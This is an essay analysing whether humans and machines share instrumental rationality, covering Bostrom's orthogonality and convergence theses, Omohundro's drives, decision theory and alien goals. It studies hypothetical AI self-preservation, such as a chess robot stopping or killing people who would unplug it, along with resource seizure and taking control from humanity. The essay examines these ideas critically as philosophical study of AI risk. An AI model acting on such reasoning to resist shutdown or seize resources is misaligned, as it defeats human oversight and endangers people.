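# Instrumental rationality in humans and machines, and the problem of alien AI goals

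## What does it mean to say that humans and machines share instrumental rationality?

The usual definition, found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), is that a person is instrumentally rational to the extent that she takes suitable means to her ends. This definition allows any ends, so a doctor who wants to stop an epidemic and a madman who wants to start a nuclear war can both choose their means well or badly.

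Philosophers developed the idea of instrumental rationality with humans in mind. Writers on artificial intelligence adopted it because it seemed to offer a way to predict what machines would do when nobody knows their goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that artificial minds could have "utterly non-anthropomorphic goals", meaning goals unlike human ones ("alien goals" for short). He added that people could still predict part of what such minds would do, because many different goals give an agent reason to use the same means. This argument is easily extended to the stronger claim that instrumental reasons are the same for people and machines, so people can see the danger in a machine even when its goal is alien. Whether that extension is sound depends a good deal on what "the same" means.

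### Goals, reasons and utility

A final goal, which some authors call a terminal goal, is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps to reach a final goal. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of people manufacturing plastic because it is useful, not because they love making it. The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Most people value their own survival for its own sake, but a machine might try to keep running only because it has work to finish.

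A means can be an action as well as a tool. An action can serve an end by causing it, as flicking a switch lights a room. It can also fulfil a precondition, as registering does for attending a conference, or prevent an obstacle, as vaccination prevents an illness that would interrupt a school year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives these examples. The last two kinds matter most for machines. A chess machine, for example, has to stay switched on to win, although staying on does not itself win the game.

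An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it serves a goal the agent has. Whether the agent has such a reason depends on both the goal and the facts. Sharadin illustrates this with an umbrella in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. If I want to stay dry and my umbrella is sound, I have an instrumental reason to put it up. I have no such reason if the umbrella is full of holes or if I want to get wet.

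Suppose someone wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Mixing the petrol with tonic fits her beliefs and her intention, yet on one common view she has no reason to do it, because reasons depend on the facts, whatever she believes. Bostrom seems to have this view in mind when he writes that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise "the true instrumental reasons for its actions".

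In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each outcome to represent how much an agent values it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the chance of rain is 30%, and a walker assigns a utility of 10 to a dry walk with free hands, 8 to a dry walk carrying an umbrella, and 0 to getting soaked. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Taking it gives 8 whatever the weather, so she should take it. If the chance of rain falls to 10%, leaving it at home gives 9, so she should leave it. If she loves the rain and assigns 10 to getting soaked, she should leave it at home whatever the chance of rain. The best act depends on her beliefs and values, but the method of calculating it is the same in each case.

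### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom begins by warning against anthropomorphism, or attributing human traits to things that lack them. In the space of all possible minds, human minds would form one small, tight cluster. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us only because we judge them against the range of human minds; their brains were nearly identical in design. Bostrom borrows an example of anthropomorphism from Yudkowsky, who describes old pulp magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists apparently assumed, without questioning it, that a giant insect would find a human woman attractive.

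An artificial mind could be stranger than an alien that evolved. The alien would probably care about food, injury, offspring and perhaps its reputation, but a machine need not care about any of these for their own sake. Bostrom's examples are a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, one that calculates digits of pi forever, and one that makes as many paperclips as it can. He thinks goals like these would be easier to build into a machine than human values.

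Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". By "intelligence" he means roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers take it to include more, such as having sensible preferences. He also allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for very complex goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could modify itself, might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which goals are likely or how hard it would be to give a machine a particular one. Some philosophers doubt that a highly intelligent agent would keep an alien goal at all.

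If almost any goal is possible, prediction looks hopeless. Bostrom offers three ways around this:

- **Design competence.** If engineers succeed in giving a machine a stable goal of their choosing, we can predict that it will pursue that goal.
- **Inheritance.** If engineers copy a machine's mind directly from a human brain, it may keep the motives of the original, though the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them.
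- **Convergent instrumental reasons.** Even with little knowledge of the final goal, we may be able to work out which nearer objectives would serve a wide range of final goals.

Prediction by design depends on engineers succeeding at a difficult task, and prediction by inheritance depends on a human template. Prediction from convergent reasons requires neither, so it is the one method that would still be available for a machine with an alien goal. It also improves as the machine becomes more intelligent, because a more intelligent machine should overlook fewer of its reasons for acting.

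Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that achieving any of several instrumental values would make an agent more likely to reach its final goal, "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue these values. He discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals intact, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. The prediction covers these general objectives, but not the particular actions a machine would take to pursue them.

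### Omohundro's "drives"

Bostrom credits the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro with the pioneering work on this. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", which he defined as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

Omohundro's usual example is a chess robot whose utility function rewards only winning games against good players. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) sorts the resulting drives into four groups. An unplugged robot wins no games, so the robot has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, and since nothing in its utility function counts against murder, it has no reason of its own not to kill them. More computing power would improve its play, as would more money for chess books and tutors. A more efficient search algorithm takes effort to develop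 once but helps for as long as the robot runs. Eventually, the robot would do well to redesign itself completely.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), given in 2008, argues that this should hold for any design because inconsistent preferences are wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, using up time and energy without ever being better off by her own standards. A system that can rewrite itself would have a reason to remove such inconsistencies, and in the limit it would behave like an agent that maximises expected utility. Bostrom is more cautious, arguing that an agent that does not expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies may lose little by keeping some of them, and saves the effort of removing them. That seems right, and it weakens the case that every advanced system will end up consistently maximising expected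 utility. It does much less to weaken the simpler point that a robot cannot play chess while it is switched off.

Bostrom keeps the underlying idea but drops the word "drive", because it suggests a felt pull that willpower sometimes resists. Filling out a tax return, for example, is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, since it averts trouble that would interfere with many other goals, but nobody has a drive to do it. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the same point with air travel. Nearly everyone on an aeroplane has bought a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere, not because they enjoy buying tickets. Similarly, a machine could protect itself without fearing death or having a component devoted to self-protection.

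### Recognising a means when the end is unknown

Arbital also illustrates how much one can learn from means alone. Travellers land on a distant planet and find a structure of giant metal pipes, crossed by superconducting cables that carry high-voltage current. They have no idea whether it makes cars, computers or something else, but they would still conclude that somebody built it for a purpose, because moving energy efficiently helps with a very wide range of purposes. A diamond and a paperclip may have no material in common, yet factories for both need power, and the best way to deliver it is probably much the same. Nobody knows whether superconductors are the best way, but Arbital claims only that the best way, whatever it is, would not vary much with the goal.

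The travellers infer from a means that some purpose exists. Bostrom predicts which means an agent will use without knowing its purpose, which requires a stronger premise. Suppose that only one alien civilisation in a hundred would lay superconducting cable. The travellers would still be right to infer builders from the cable, provided that geology produces such cable far more rarely than that. But an astronomer who already knew that the planet had a civilisation, and predicted that it would lay superconducting cable, would be wrong ninety-nine times in a hundred.

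The forward prediction can still hold if either most goals lead to the same means or the forecaster describes the means broadly enough to cover many different ways of doing the job. Arbital relies partly on breadth, since "acquire resources" is a safer prediction than "acquire resources by mining them using pickaxes". But a broad prediction is less helpful to people deciding what to prepare for.

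### From shared reasons to danger

The argument that interests people who worry about AI joins these pieces together. It runs roughly as follows.

1. What an agent has instrumental reason to do does not depend on what kind of being it is. It depends on the agent's goals and circumstances.
2. A sufficiently capable machine will recognise its instrumental reasons and follow them.
3. Most final goals call for some of the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources.
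4. Some of those means harm people.
5. So people can see that such a machine would be dangerous without knowing its final goal.

Step 1 has wide support. Sharadin notes that almost everyone accepts that an instrumental reason exists only where an action promotes one of the agent's goals, and this condition does not depend on what the agent is made of. But an agent's circumstances include what it can do, and people and machines differ in this, so they may have different reasons even when they share a goal. Bostrom observes that a program that can easily copy itself exactly may have little reason to protect any one copy, and more reason to make sure that the copies keep its goals. A person with the same final goal would have to protect her only body.

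Step 2 contains two claims, that the machine recognises its reasons and that it acts on them. Bostrom's remark that intelligence helps an agent recognise its reasons supports the first claim more directly than the second.

The words "call for" in step 3 require more than that a means would help, because there may be stronger reasons against using it. In Arbital's example, a traveller could reach San Francisco by buying a plane ticket for $20,000. That would serve her goal better than staying at home, but another seller offers a ticket for $400. Similarly, predicting that a machine will seize resources requires believing that no course without the seizure would serve its goal better. Whether most possible goals meet that condition is partly a mathematical question, and Sharadin denies that the usual accounts of what it is to promote a goal support the conclusion that most do.

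Bostrom argues that a machine could have reason to harm people, even without hating them, because they might threaten it or its goals and because their bodies are physical resources. He grants that in some situations a machine would best serve its goal by cooperating with people or promoting their welfare. But he worries that a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi would stop cooperating as soon as it expected that doing so would yield more digits.

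Sharadin points out that older philosophers used the same kind of reasoning to reach more benign conclusions. On one common reading, Kant argued that people have reason to want a world in which they help each other, because beings of limited strength and knowledge will sometimes need help whatever their goals are. John Rawls held that rational people want certain "primary goods" whatever their idea of a good life. Kant's argument explicitly depends on the agents' limits. Agents without those limits may lack this reason to want a helpful world, even though the rule that one should take suitable means to one's ends still applies to them.

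### Three senses of "the same"

The claim that humans and machines share instrumental rationality can mean at least three things, and an argument for one may not support the others.

The **shared standard** claim is that one norm of means-end reasoning applies to every agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes a minimal account of rationality that could serve as this norm. It sets aside which values are appropriate and considers how an agent's attitudes fit together. The umbrella calculation works for any creature or program that has probabilities and utilities to put into it.

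**Shared process** is the claim that humans and machines in fact reason from ends to means in the same way. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued for something like this about extraterrestrials in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985). He expected aliens to think in ways similar to ours, because every problem-solver faces limits of space, time and materials, but he called his own arguments "very weak".

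**Shared means** is Bostrom's convergence thesis, the claim that agents with different final goals arrive at the same instrumental goals. The draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?* shows how far he takes it with the example of an agent that might want something too alien to describe in English. On Bostrom's view, even this agent would probably want to survive.

One of these claims can easily be true without the others. The walker who hates rain and the one who loves it are judged by the same standard but choose opposite means. Agents can also share a means without sharing the process that leads them to it. Humans and Arbital's ideal paperclip maximiser both gather information, but humans have a separate appetite for finding things out, which natural selection gave them. The maximiser has no such appetite and instead works out how many more paperclips a given fact would help it make.

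The argument for danger uses the shared standard in step 1 and shared means in step 3. Step 2 requires a machine that is good at finding means, by whatever process. A shared process comes in, if at all, when people fill in the details by imagining themselves in the machine's place. Yudkowsky and Soares do this in "Instrumental Convergence," from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they ask what they would do in the position of a superintelligence. They treat their answers as a minimum, reasoning that a more capable agent should find strategies at least as useful as theirs. The machine need not think as they do for this reasoning to work, but they must be right about what would be useful to it.

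Neither Bostrom nor Omohundro asserts in these works that humans and machines have identical reasons, though Omohundro comes closest. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) rejects the charge of anthropomorphism and says that the drives apply to any system that is trying to accomplish something, including biological minds, companies, insect hives and bacteria. He exempts "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off. Since a bacterium does not deliberate, he can hardly mean that all these systems reason in the same way.

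The claim that humans and machines have the same instrumental reasons is a reconstruction of Bostrom's view, and it goes further than he does. He claims only that such reasons hold across a wide range of goals and situations, so one odd goal that gives no reason for self-preservation would not refute him. His account of humans also leaves room for differences. He notes that people accumulate wealth well beyond their bodily needs, in large part to gain status, friends and mates. A machine without rivals or companions would have none of those reasons, but Bostrom still expects it to gather resources for more computers, backup copies and stronger defences.

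## Is there one standard of instrumental rationality for every agent?

The claim that all agents share one standard is the easiest of the three to defend. The norm "take the necessary means to your ends" applies to anyone who has ends, and it doesn't refer to human bodies, feelings or goals. It applies equally to the doctor who wants to stop an epidemic and the madman who wants a nuclear war, and it would still apply to the madman if he were a machine.

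Expected utility theory extends the same idea to uncertain outcomes. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that maximising expected utility is compatible with any ranking of outcomes. We therefore can't infer what an agent wants just from assuming that it maximises expected utility. Tarsney calls this assumption the standard one about instrumental rationality in AI safety research, though he grants that it is substantive.

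There is also an argument that every agent needs some norm of this kind. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, Achilles tries to make a Tortoise draw a conclusion from premises it already accepts. He adds a premise stating that the conclusion follows, and the Tortoise accepts that too but still doesn't draw the conclusion. Some philosophers have imagined a practical version, in which an agent has ends and knows the means to them but never takes those means. Giving this agent the extra end of being instrumentally rational would not help, because it would not act on that end either. Similarly, a programmer could not repair a machine with this defect by adding an item to its utility function. An agent seems to need the capacity for means-end reasoning before any of its goals can affect what it does.

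### Why the norm might bind anyone

People often credit David Hume with the view that reason can find means but cannot judge ends. He wrote in 1739–40 that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger. (Whether reason can judge ends is a separate question, which matters for whether an intelligent machine would keep an alien goal.) Hume did allow that a choice can be faulty when it rests on a false belief, as when a driver takes a road he wrongly thinks leads to his destination. But he put the fault in the belief, because he thought that reason discovers truth and falsehood and that an intention cannot be true or false. Several philosophers therefore read him as denying that any norm of instrumental reason exists.

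John Broome gives an example of what this leaves out. A man knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only through the window. He intends to live, yet he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. He has no false beliefs, but he is clearly instrumentally irrational. A machine could fail in the same way. A robot might correctly work out that it must recharge to finish its task, but carry on without recharging until its battery is flat.

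Kant would say that the man in the hotel violates a hypothetical imperative, a command that applies only to people with a particular end. An example is "If you intend to go to law school, take the entrance exam." A categorical imperative, such as the command to help someone drowning nearby, applies whatever one's ends are. Kant thought hypothetical imperatives needed no special discussion because, he wrote, whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means within his power, so far as reason has decisive influence on him. The condition about reason matters because, in Kant's view, imperatives address a will that could fail to follow them. If a machine could not help choosing the best means, the norm would describe its behaviour but not guide it.

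The philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks Kant left instrumental rationality partly unexplained. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, Korsgaard (2008) argues that rationalists cannot explain how the norm of taking the means to our ends motivates us, and that empiricists cannot explain how it guides us. On her account, to will an end is to commit oneself to bringing it about, so someone who wills an end but neglects the means breaks a law she has given herself. Korsgaard also concludes that reason cannot require us to take the means to our ends unless it also requires us to have certain ends.

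If she is right, the norm may bind fewer agents than it seems to. A program that searches for the highest-scoring move may not commit itself to anything. Her account also has difficulty with some human cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a weak-willed person can pursue an end without seeing anything good in it, and can still pursue it well or badly.

This dispute matters little, though, for predicting what machines will do. Korsgaard asks why an agent ought to take the means to its ends. Bostrom wants to know whether it will, so he focuses on skill at means-end reasoning, which affects how different systems would behave.

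### Narrow and wide scope

The wording of the norm makes more difference to what it requires. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. On the narrow-scope reading, reason therefore requires him to intend the killing. On the wide-scope reading, reason requires only that he not hold this intention and this belief while failing to intend the killing. He can comply by intending the killing, giving up the intention to stay in power, or revising the belief.

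The narrow reading faces the bootstrapping problem. If rational requirements tell us what we ought to do, the ruler can make it true that he ought to kill someone simply by adopting a goal that requires it. Rippon's *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* favours the wide reading because it avoids this result. The wide reading also allows us to explain what is rational about reasoning cleverly towards a bad end.

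But these options are not equally open to every agent. If the ruler cannot change his intention or his belief, he can satisfy the wide-scope norm only by intending to kill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* raises this difficulty. A machine with a fixed final goal and accurate beliefs would be in a similar position whenever a harmful act was the only means to its goal. A person who saw the harm her plan would do could usually abandon the plan. The machine could abandon an intermediate goal as easily as she could, but not its final goal.

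On either reading, the norm demands only so much, because it applies only when the act really is the only means. Someone who intends to go to Alaska and knows she could fly there is not irrational if she refuses to fly because she plans to go by sea.

### Raz's doubt

In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) doubts that there is a distinct instrumental norm at all. He points out that it seems wrong to think a would-be murderer can create a reason to poison his victim just by making the killing his goal. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, agrees that merely adopting an end does not give anyone a reason to pursue it. Raz holds that there are instrumental reasons, but that they come from the value of what an act would help to bring about, whether or not anyone has that as an end. In his example, Annabel cares only about her career, so feeding her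 two-year-old is not one of her ends, but she still has a reason to buy the child food.

Raz also thinks that failing to take the means to an end is often the same kind of failure as not adopting the right ends, even if we call it "instrumental irrationality". A lecturer who believes he ought to care about his teaching, but does not, shows weakness in adopting ends. If he does care, but fails to write the detailed essay comments he believes are essential to teaching well, he shows weakness in taking the means.

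On this view, a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to gather steel unless something worthwhile came of it. That seems to threaten the first step in the argument for danger, which derived an agent's instrumental reasons from its goals and circumstances. But I think the argument can do without reasons in Raz's sense. It needs only a machine that chooses acts by how well they serve its goal, and we can judge how well it does this without thinking it ought to. Raz accepts that our ends affect what it is rational for us to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates him with the view that failing to take the means to its ends shows that an agent's rational capacities are working badly, much as failing to see a nearby object shows poor eyesight.

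### What it takes to promote a goal

Most of the means Bostrom discusses are useful but not strictly necessary. A chess machine would play better with more computers, but it can play without them. Whether it has an instrumental reason to acquire them depends on what it means for an act to "promote" a goal. Sharadin argues that neither of the two main philosophical accounts of promotion supports Bostrom's conclusion.

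On the probabilistic account, an act promotes a goal if it makes achieving the goal more likely than some baseline would, but it is hard to say what the baseline should be. One option is doing nothing. Sharadin imagines a job applicant, Artie, who will get the job if he does nothing and lose it if he does anything at all, such as asking how his application is going. Doing nothing is the only way Artie can get the job, but it can't raise his chances above the baseline, because it is the baseline. The account therefore implies that doing nothing does not promote his goal.

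Comparing the act with not doing it also fails. Suppose that Artie will get the job if he writes to either the head of department or the dean, and that he would write to the dean if he did not write to the head. Writing to the head guarantees that he gets the job, but he would also get it if he did not write to her, so the comparison wrongly implies that writing to her does not promote his goal.

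A third option is to compare the chance of success just after the act with the chance just before it. Artie now has the job and wants tenure. His chance of getting it is 95% if he publishes regularly, 75% if he publishes sporadically and 0.1% if he never publishes. The probabilities that he will choose these courses are 88%, 10% and 2%. Before he chooses, his chance of tenure is 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001, or about 91%. Publishing sporadically would reduce this to 75%, so the account implies that it works against his goal. That seems absurd, because he would almost certainly be denied tenure if he published nothing.

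Sharadin avoids all three problems by treating promotion as a comparison between two acts. Publishing sporadically promotes Artie's goal compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. If promotion always involves a comparison, so do instrumental reasons. We then have to ask what the alternative is when a machine has a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources.

If the alternative is acquiring nothing, almost any goal would give the machine such a reason. But that is worrying only if those are its only choices. Sharadin compares this with a man called Brett, who has a reason to eat people rather than eat poison, almost whatever he wants. We would need to avoid Brett only if he were likely to face that choice. If the alternative is acquiring a moderate amount, a reason to acquire more would be much more worrying, but many goals do not provide one. Someone who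 wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

On the fit-based account, an act promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. If the goal is to count all the grains of sand on a beach, each grain counted improves the match. Sharadin argues that acquiring vast resources does not in itself improve the match, unless having those resources is part of the goal. That seems right, but by the same argument, buying a lamp to count after dark would not promote the count, and an account of means has to allow for such preparations. Supporters of the fit-based account usually add that raising the probability of success also counts as promotion. Sharadin replies that this brings back the problems of the probabilistic account.

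His comparisons expose a gap in the quick version of the convergence argument. However, expected utility theory already compares options, so an argument built on it doesn't need a separate definition of promotion. It still has to show that, for most goals, acquiring extreme resources is better than every other option, including the moderate ones.

Sharadin gives one reason to doubt that an agent should pursue vast resources, even for an open-ended goal such as calculating digits of pi. Vast resources would help, but pursuing them is harder than pursuing moderate resources, and failure could be far worse.

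### Attitudes to risk

Philosophers disagree about how much a possible disaster should count against a plan. In expected utility theory, the disaster counts in proportion to its probability. Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that a rational agent may give it more weight than that.

In her theory, an agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For a gamble that gives utility b with probability p and a lower utility a otherwise, the value is a + r(p) × (b − a). If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might have r(p) = p², which values the gamble at the expected utility of running it twice and receiving the worse of the two outcomes.

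Suppose the chance of rain in the umbrella example is now 15%, with the same utilities as before (10 for staying dry with free hands, 8 for carrying the umbrella, 0 for getting soaked). Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.85 × 10 = 8.5, which is more than 8, so a walker who maximises expected utility leaves it. For the cautious walker, leaving it is worth only 0.85² × 10 = 7.225, so she takes it. The two walkers have the same beliefs and utilities, but on the standard view the cautious one is making a mistake. Buchak thinks neither is, because the requirement to take suitable means to one's ends does not determine how to weigh a good chance of doing well against a small chance of doing badly.

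The dispute matters less when an agent faces the same gamble many times and can choose one policy for all of them. Across 1,000 such walks, always leaving the umbrella at home gives a total of around 8,500 and almost never less than the 8,000 from always carrying it, so even the cautious walker would leave it. A machine that makes millions of small decisions might therefore behave much like a maximiser of expected utility in most of them, whatever its attitude to risk. An attempt to take control from humanity would presumably not be a repeated gamble.

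### Can others exploit an agent that breaks the rules?

Some writers think that capable machines will conform to expected utility theory. As Tarsney describes the argument, agents that do not maximise expected utility expose themselves to sure losses, and an optimisation process would penalise those losses and so eliminate the behaviour. This generalises Omohundro's point about the traveller who wastes energy by going in circles. Tarsney is sceptical of the argument and cites critical work by Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales.

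Suppose an agent prefers a job in Paris to the same job with slightly lower pay, but has no preference between either of these and a job in Tokyo. This differs from indifference, because a small pay rise in Paris or Tokyo would not create a preference between them. Expected utility theory does not permit such gaps in an agent's preferences, because it assigns every option a number, and any two numbers can be compared. The standard argument against these gaps is that someone could persuade the agent to swap the Paris job for the Tokyo job, and then the Tokyo job for the lower-paid Paris job. The agent has no objection to either swap, but ends up with a worse job than it started with.

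In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), Thornley replies that the agent could keep the gap and still avoid the loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the better-paid job in Paris, it would refuse the second swap. Thornley also argues that the theorems people usually cite do not support the claim that an agent must accept a sure loss if its preferences violate certain conditions. The theorems show only that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if its preferences satisfy those conditions.

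Under this rule, an agent's choices depend on what it chose earlier, whereas the maximisers in Tarsney's model ignore their past choices. I see no reason to call the first kind of agent less skilled at finding means. Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* also concludes that the argument from exploitation fails. An exploitable pattern of choice causes no loss until someone exploits it, and training can penalise only losses that occur in training. We need to test present AI systems to find out how consistent they are.

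### A dilemma between copies

Even agents who agree that they should maximise expected utility can disagree about how to calculate it. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose that each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Now let the players be two exact copies of one program, with the same inputs and no way to communicate, and suppose each cares only about its own score.

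An agent that follows causal decision theory considers what its choice would cause, and its choice has no effect on the copy. If the copy cooperates, defecting gives 5 instead of 3, and if the copy defects, defecting gives 1 instead of 0. So the agent defects. The copy reasons the same way, and each gets 1.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory judges each choice by how well it can expect to do, given that it makes that choice. Since the copy runs the same program, the agent's own choice is excellent evidence of the copy's choice. The agent can expect 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates, and each copy gets 3.

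Cooperating can have the higher evidential value even if the copies are imperfect. If the probability that the other player makes the same choice is p, the evidential value of cooperating is 3p and that of defecting is p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p. Cooperating therefore has the higher value when p is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. The causal reasoner defects at any p, because defecting scores at least 1 more whatever the copy chooses.

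Defenders of causal theory say that the cooperator mistakes evidence of a good result for a cause of it. Given what the copy in fact does, the cooperator would have scored more by defecting. Defenders of evidential theory point out that their agents predictably end up with 3 while causal agents end up with 1. The principle that agents should take suitable means to their ends doesn't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether cooperating is a means to a high score.

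People rarely face this problem because they have no exact copies, but software that copies itself could face it often. Bostrom suggests that an agent might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let others verify that it had adopted this goal. The agent would then be playing a different game, because it would no longer care only about its score.

The dilemma also disappears if the copies share an impersonal goal. If both programs have the goal of there being as many paperclips as possible, and the scores stand for paperclips, only the total matters to each. The total is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. Each program then does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so the two theories agree. Whether copies of a machine would cooperate may therefore depend on their decision theory if their goals are selfish, but it need not if they share an impersonal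 goal.

### Limited time and memory

The agents in these examples can work out the best choice without effort, but no real agent can always do that. A chess player with ten seconds left should not try to examine every possible sequence of moves. The economist Herbert Simon called rational choice under such limits "bounded rationality", and argued that people often look for a good enough option instead of the best one.

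Suppose an agent has found an option worth 8 and expects that further searching would turn up one worth 10. If the search would use up time and opportunities worth 3, the agent should take the first option. If the time and opportunities are worth only 0.5, it should keep searching. A fast machine and a slow person with the same goal and the same beliefs about the options could therefore be right to use different methods.

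The resources that thinking requires can even affect an agent's goals. Bostrom points out that if part of a utility function takes a lot of storage or processing and is unlikely ever to make a difference, an agent has a reason to simplify or delete that part. He also allows that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully instrumentally rational in every domain.

One could keep a single standard by saying that every agent should make the best use of whatever time and memory it has. But deciding how long to think also takes time, as does deciding how long to spend on that decision. At some point an agent has to rely on a habit or rule it has not checked, and which ones work well depends on the problems it faces.

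An agent may also have to allow for its own future failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Professor Procrastinate, who has been invited to review a book. It would be best for him to accept and write the review, but if he accepts he will probably never write it. Some philosophers think he should decline because he wouldn't write the review, while others think he should accept because he could write it. A machine that could modify itself to make sure it finished the review would not face this question in the same form.

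A minimal norm survives these disagreements. An agent makes a mistake if it has a goal, sees that it can reach the goal only by taking a certain step, and neither takes the step nor gives up the goal. This norm applies to people and machines, and it is enough to support some of Bostrom's predictions. A chess robot that can stay switched on without giving anything up or taking any risk will win more games by doing so, whether it is cautious or bold and whether it reasons causally or evidentially. But fighting the people who might unplug it would be a gamble, and two robots with the same goal and the same beliefs could rationally disagree about whether to take it.

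## Can an agent have a goal that no human could share or understand?

The cautious chess robot and the bold one have a goal that anyone can name, but Bostrom's phrase "utterly non-anthropomorphic goals" also covers machines whose goals nobody could name, and perhaps machines for which the word "goal" hardly fits. How much we can predict from instrumental reasons depends on which kind of machine we mean.

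### Three degrees of alien goal

In the mildest case of an alien goal, an agent values a familiar thing in an unfamiliar way. In a more radical case, it may value something that human concepts cannot express. In the most extreme case, a system may have nothing that clearly corresponds to a belief or desire, so we would struggle to say whether it wants anything.

The paperclip maximiser's goal is alien only to the mildest degree. Everyone knows what a paperclip is, and anyone could check whether the machine had made more of them. The goal is strange because the machine values paperclips for their own sake, without limit, and values nothing else. The machines that count sand or calculate pi are alien in the same way. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* adds machines that want only to dance the Macarena, reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron or put the Nike symbol on the face of the moon.

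Humans can come close to sharing such goals. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and on lawns. He supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. We find his goal odd, but we easily understand why he needs money to live while he pursues it.

Gallow also allows that a superintelligent agent might want something "too cognitively alien to be described in English". Nobody can give an example, but people might be to a superintelligence as a dog is to an owner who is saving for her pension. The dog can learn that she leaves at eight and comes back at six, but no amount of training will give it the concept of a pension. Some goals are beyond people only for a time, though. Nobody in 1500 could have stated the goal of detecting a Higgs boson, but a bright student could have learned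 to if taught enough physics.

Gallow represents an agent's desires with what amounts to a utility function over all the ways the world could be, and counts any such function as a possible set of desires. Even in a tiny version of this model, hardly any goals could have their own twenty-word description. Suppose there are only 100 possible outcomes, and a goal is a ranking of them from best to worst. There are 100! rankings, or about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows only 10⁸⁰ strings of twenty words, and most of those are nonsense.

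A person could write out any of the rankings as a list and use it to judge how well the agent had done, without seeing any pattern or point in it. A goal is inexpressible in a stronger sense if the agent cares about differences between outcomes that we cannot describe. A real machine would presumably have to store its goal compactly, so its goal is unlikely to be as disorderly as most of these rankings. But a goal with a short description in the machine's terms might need an impractically long one in ours.

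In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that if we could translate none of a creature's supposed language, we would have no grounds for thinking that it was speaking. One could argue similarly that if nobody can say anything about what a system aims at, we have no grounds for thinking that it has a goal. The example of the travellers who found superconducting cable partly answers this, since they could recognise that something had a purpose without knowing the purpose. And even if we had no evidence of a goal, the system could still have one, just as people save for pensions although the dog has no evidence that they do.

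Bostrom mentions the extreme degree only in passing, while defending the orthogonality thesis. He suggests that engineers might build a highly intelligent "optimization process" with "no clear functional analogues" to human beliefs and desires. Natural selection is a rough analogy, since it produced wings and eyes without representing flight or sight. He also imagines software agents that swap memories and skills so freely that they form a "functional soup", in which counting final goals might make more sense than counting persons.

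These systems lack a recognisable psychology or a stable body, but they still have final goals. Gallow raises the more basic question of why an intelligent system must want anything. Perhaps a program could play chess, direct air traffic and calculate digits of pi without wanting to, much as a calculator adds without wanting to. A system with no final goals would have no instrumental goals either, so the convergence thesis would not apply to it.

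The standard examples of alien goals are all of the mildest kind, since no author can write down a goal that nobody can describe, so we test the convergence thesis on easy cases. We can see that a paperclip maximiser would have a use for steel and electricity because we know how people make paperclips. Nobody could make the same check for an inexpressible goal, so the case for convergence there has to rest entirely on general arguments.

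### Can an agent want just anything?

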